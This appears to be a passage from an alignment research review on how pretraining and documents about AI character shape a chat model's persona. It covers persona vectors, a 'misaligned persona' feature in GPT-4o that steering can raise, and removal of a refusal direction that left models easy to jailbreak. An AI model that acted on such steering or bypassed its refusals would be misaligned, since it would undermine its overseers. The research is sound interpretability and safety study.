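The three training studies draw their conclusions about internal characters almost entirely from behavior. Tice and colleagues measured which answers the models chose. *Story Imprinting* explains its results in terms of internal states but doesn't measure them. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* intervened on activations once, by removing a direction that controls refusals. All the models became easy to jailbreak, but those with early reflections kept their lead on the constitution and the dilemmas. The values therefore don't depend on that direction, though the test doesn't identify what produces them.

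*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) follows the directions for four character traits through the training of two open models. In OLMo-3, the directions were already present after 0.22% of pretraining, and directions taken from the pretrained model could still largely steer the finished chat model. Chat training changed how strongly the model expressed the traits but did not erase the directions. This supports the first half of the persona account, that a chat model's traits rely on representations from pretraining. It also means that a model can already represent such traits when it trains on a document about an AI's character, so the document would not have to create those representations.

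Marks and colleagues collect similar findings. For example, a direction that separates the assistant from other characters also exists in pretrained models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that such evidence may be biased, because features that chat training reuses may be easier to interpret than features it creates, and researchers report what they can interpret.

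OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes a "misaligned persona" feature in GPT-4o that is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. Steering the model with this feature can increase or reduce misbehavior. The researchers found the feature after training the model on demonstrations of wrong answers, so this is not evidence that descriptions in training documents act through the same feature.

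In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined how a model represents whoever is speaking. They had Gemma 3 4B, a small chat model from Google, write stories and answer users as itself and in four roles: a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog named Poppy. From 42,500 samples, they collected SAE features at three layers, at the tokens between turns and at the words "I" and "you". They discarded features that were rarely active, about equally active in every setting, or dependent on the exact wording of the prompt, which left 108 features at the early layer, 225 at the middle layer and 196 at the late layer. They then steered the model with each feature and had another model describe the effect.

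Fifteen of the features evoke the assistant in other speakers, and their effects become narrower with depth:

| Effect of strengthening the feature | Early layer | Middle layer | Late layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant interrupts to comment on the role or story | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| A character keeps its identity but acts like the assistant, for example by offering help | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| A character takes on part of the assistant's identity, for example as an AI | 3 | 1 | 1 |

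Most of these features were also active without steering when Gemma played a role. One feature, which makes the model comfort the user and validate their feelings, was active in at least 99.5% of samples for the assistant and for every role, including the dog. In stories, the features for the assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2% of samples, except for one at the early layer. Gemma apparently keeps the assistant character active and adds the role to it when it plays a dog, but can write a character in a story without the assistant character.

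This affects how researchers should test whether a described trait belongs to the assistant. A trait that does should fade when the model plays someone else, unless the role keeps much of the assistant. In that case the trait may persist, and its persistence would not count against the persona account. Having the model write a story is a better comparison.

Danilov and colleagues also found two features that are active when Gemma speaks from inside a character. One was active in 100% of the story samples and 4.3% of the ordinary assistant samples. Weakening both made Gemma sound like an assistant attempting a story. In ordinary chats, that feature was active most often when users expressed stress (23%) or anger (16%), and the assistant then sometimes became theatrical, with stage directions. A model's character can therefore change without new documents or new training, which could mislead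 anyone who compares its behavior before and after training.

The method may explain why the assistant appears to be absent from story characters even though their habits pass to the assistant. The researchers began by removing features that were equally active in chats, roles and stories. Such features, for politeness or expertise for example, are the obvious candidates for carrying a habit from one to another. The results therefore describe what distinguishes the speakers and can't rule out that the speakers share a great deal. The researchers also studied only one small model in detail, with a shorter check on Llama 3.1 8B, and steered at twice each feature's highest normal activity, which can have effects that the feature never has in ordinary use.

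None of these internal studies compares a model before and after training on descriptions. The closest evidence is still Haiku's reward-model-bias features, which were active in chats and almost nowhere else. Tice and colleagues have released their models, so a direct test is possible. Researchers could measure activations along trait directions in each model, before and after chat training, at the start of the assistant's turn and at the start of a human character's speech. If the documents about badly behaved AI shifted only the assistant toward bad traits, that would support the persona account. The same measurements might also explain why the model trained on those documents ended up better behaved than the one trained on ordinary text. They could show whether chat training reversed the assistant's shift or left it in place and changed only the assistant's answers.
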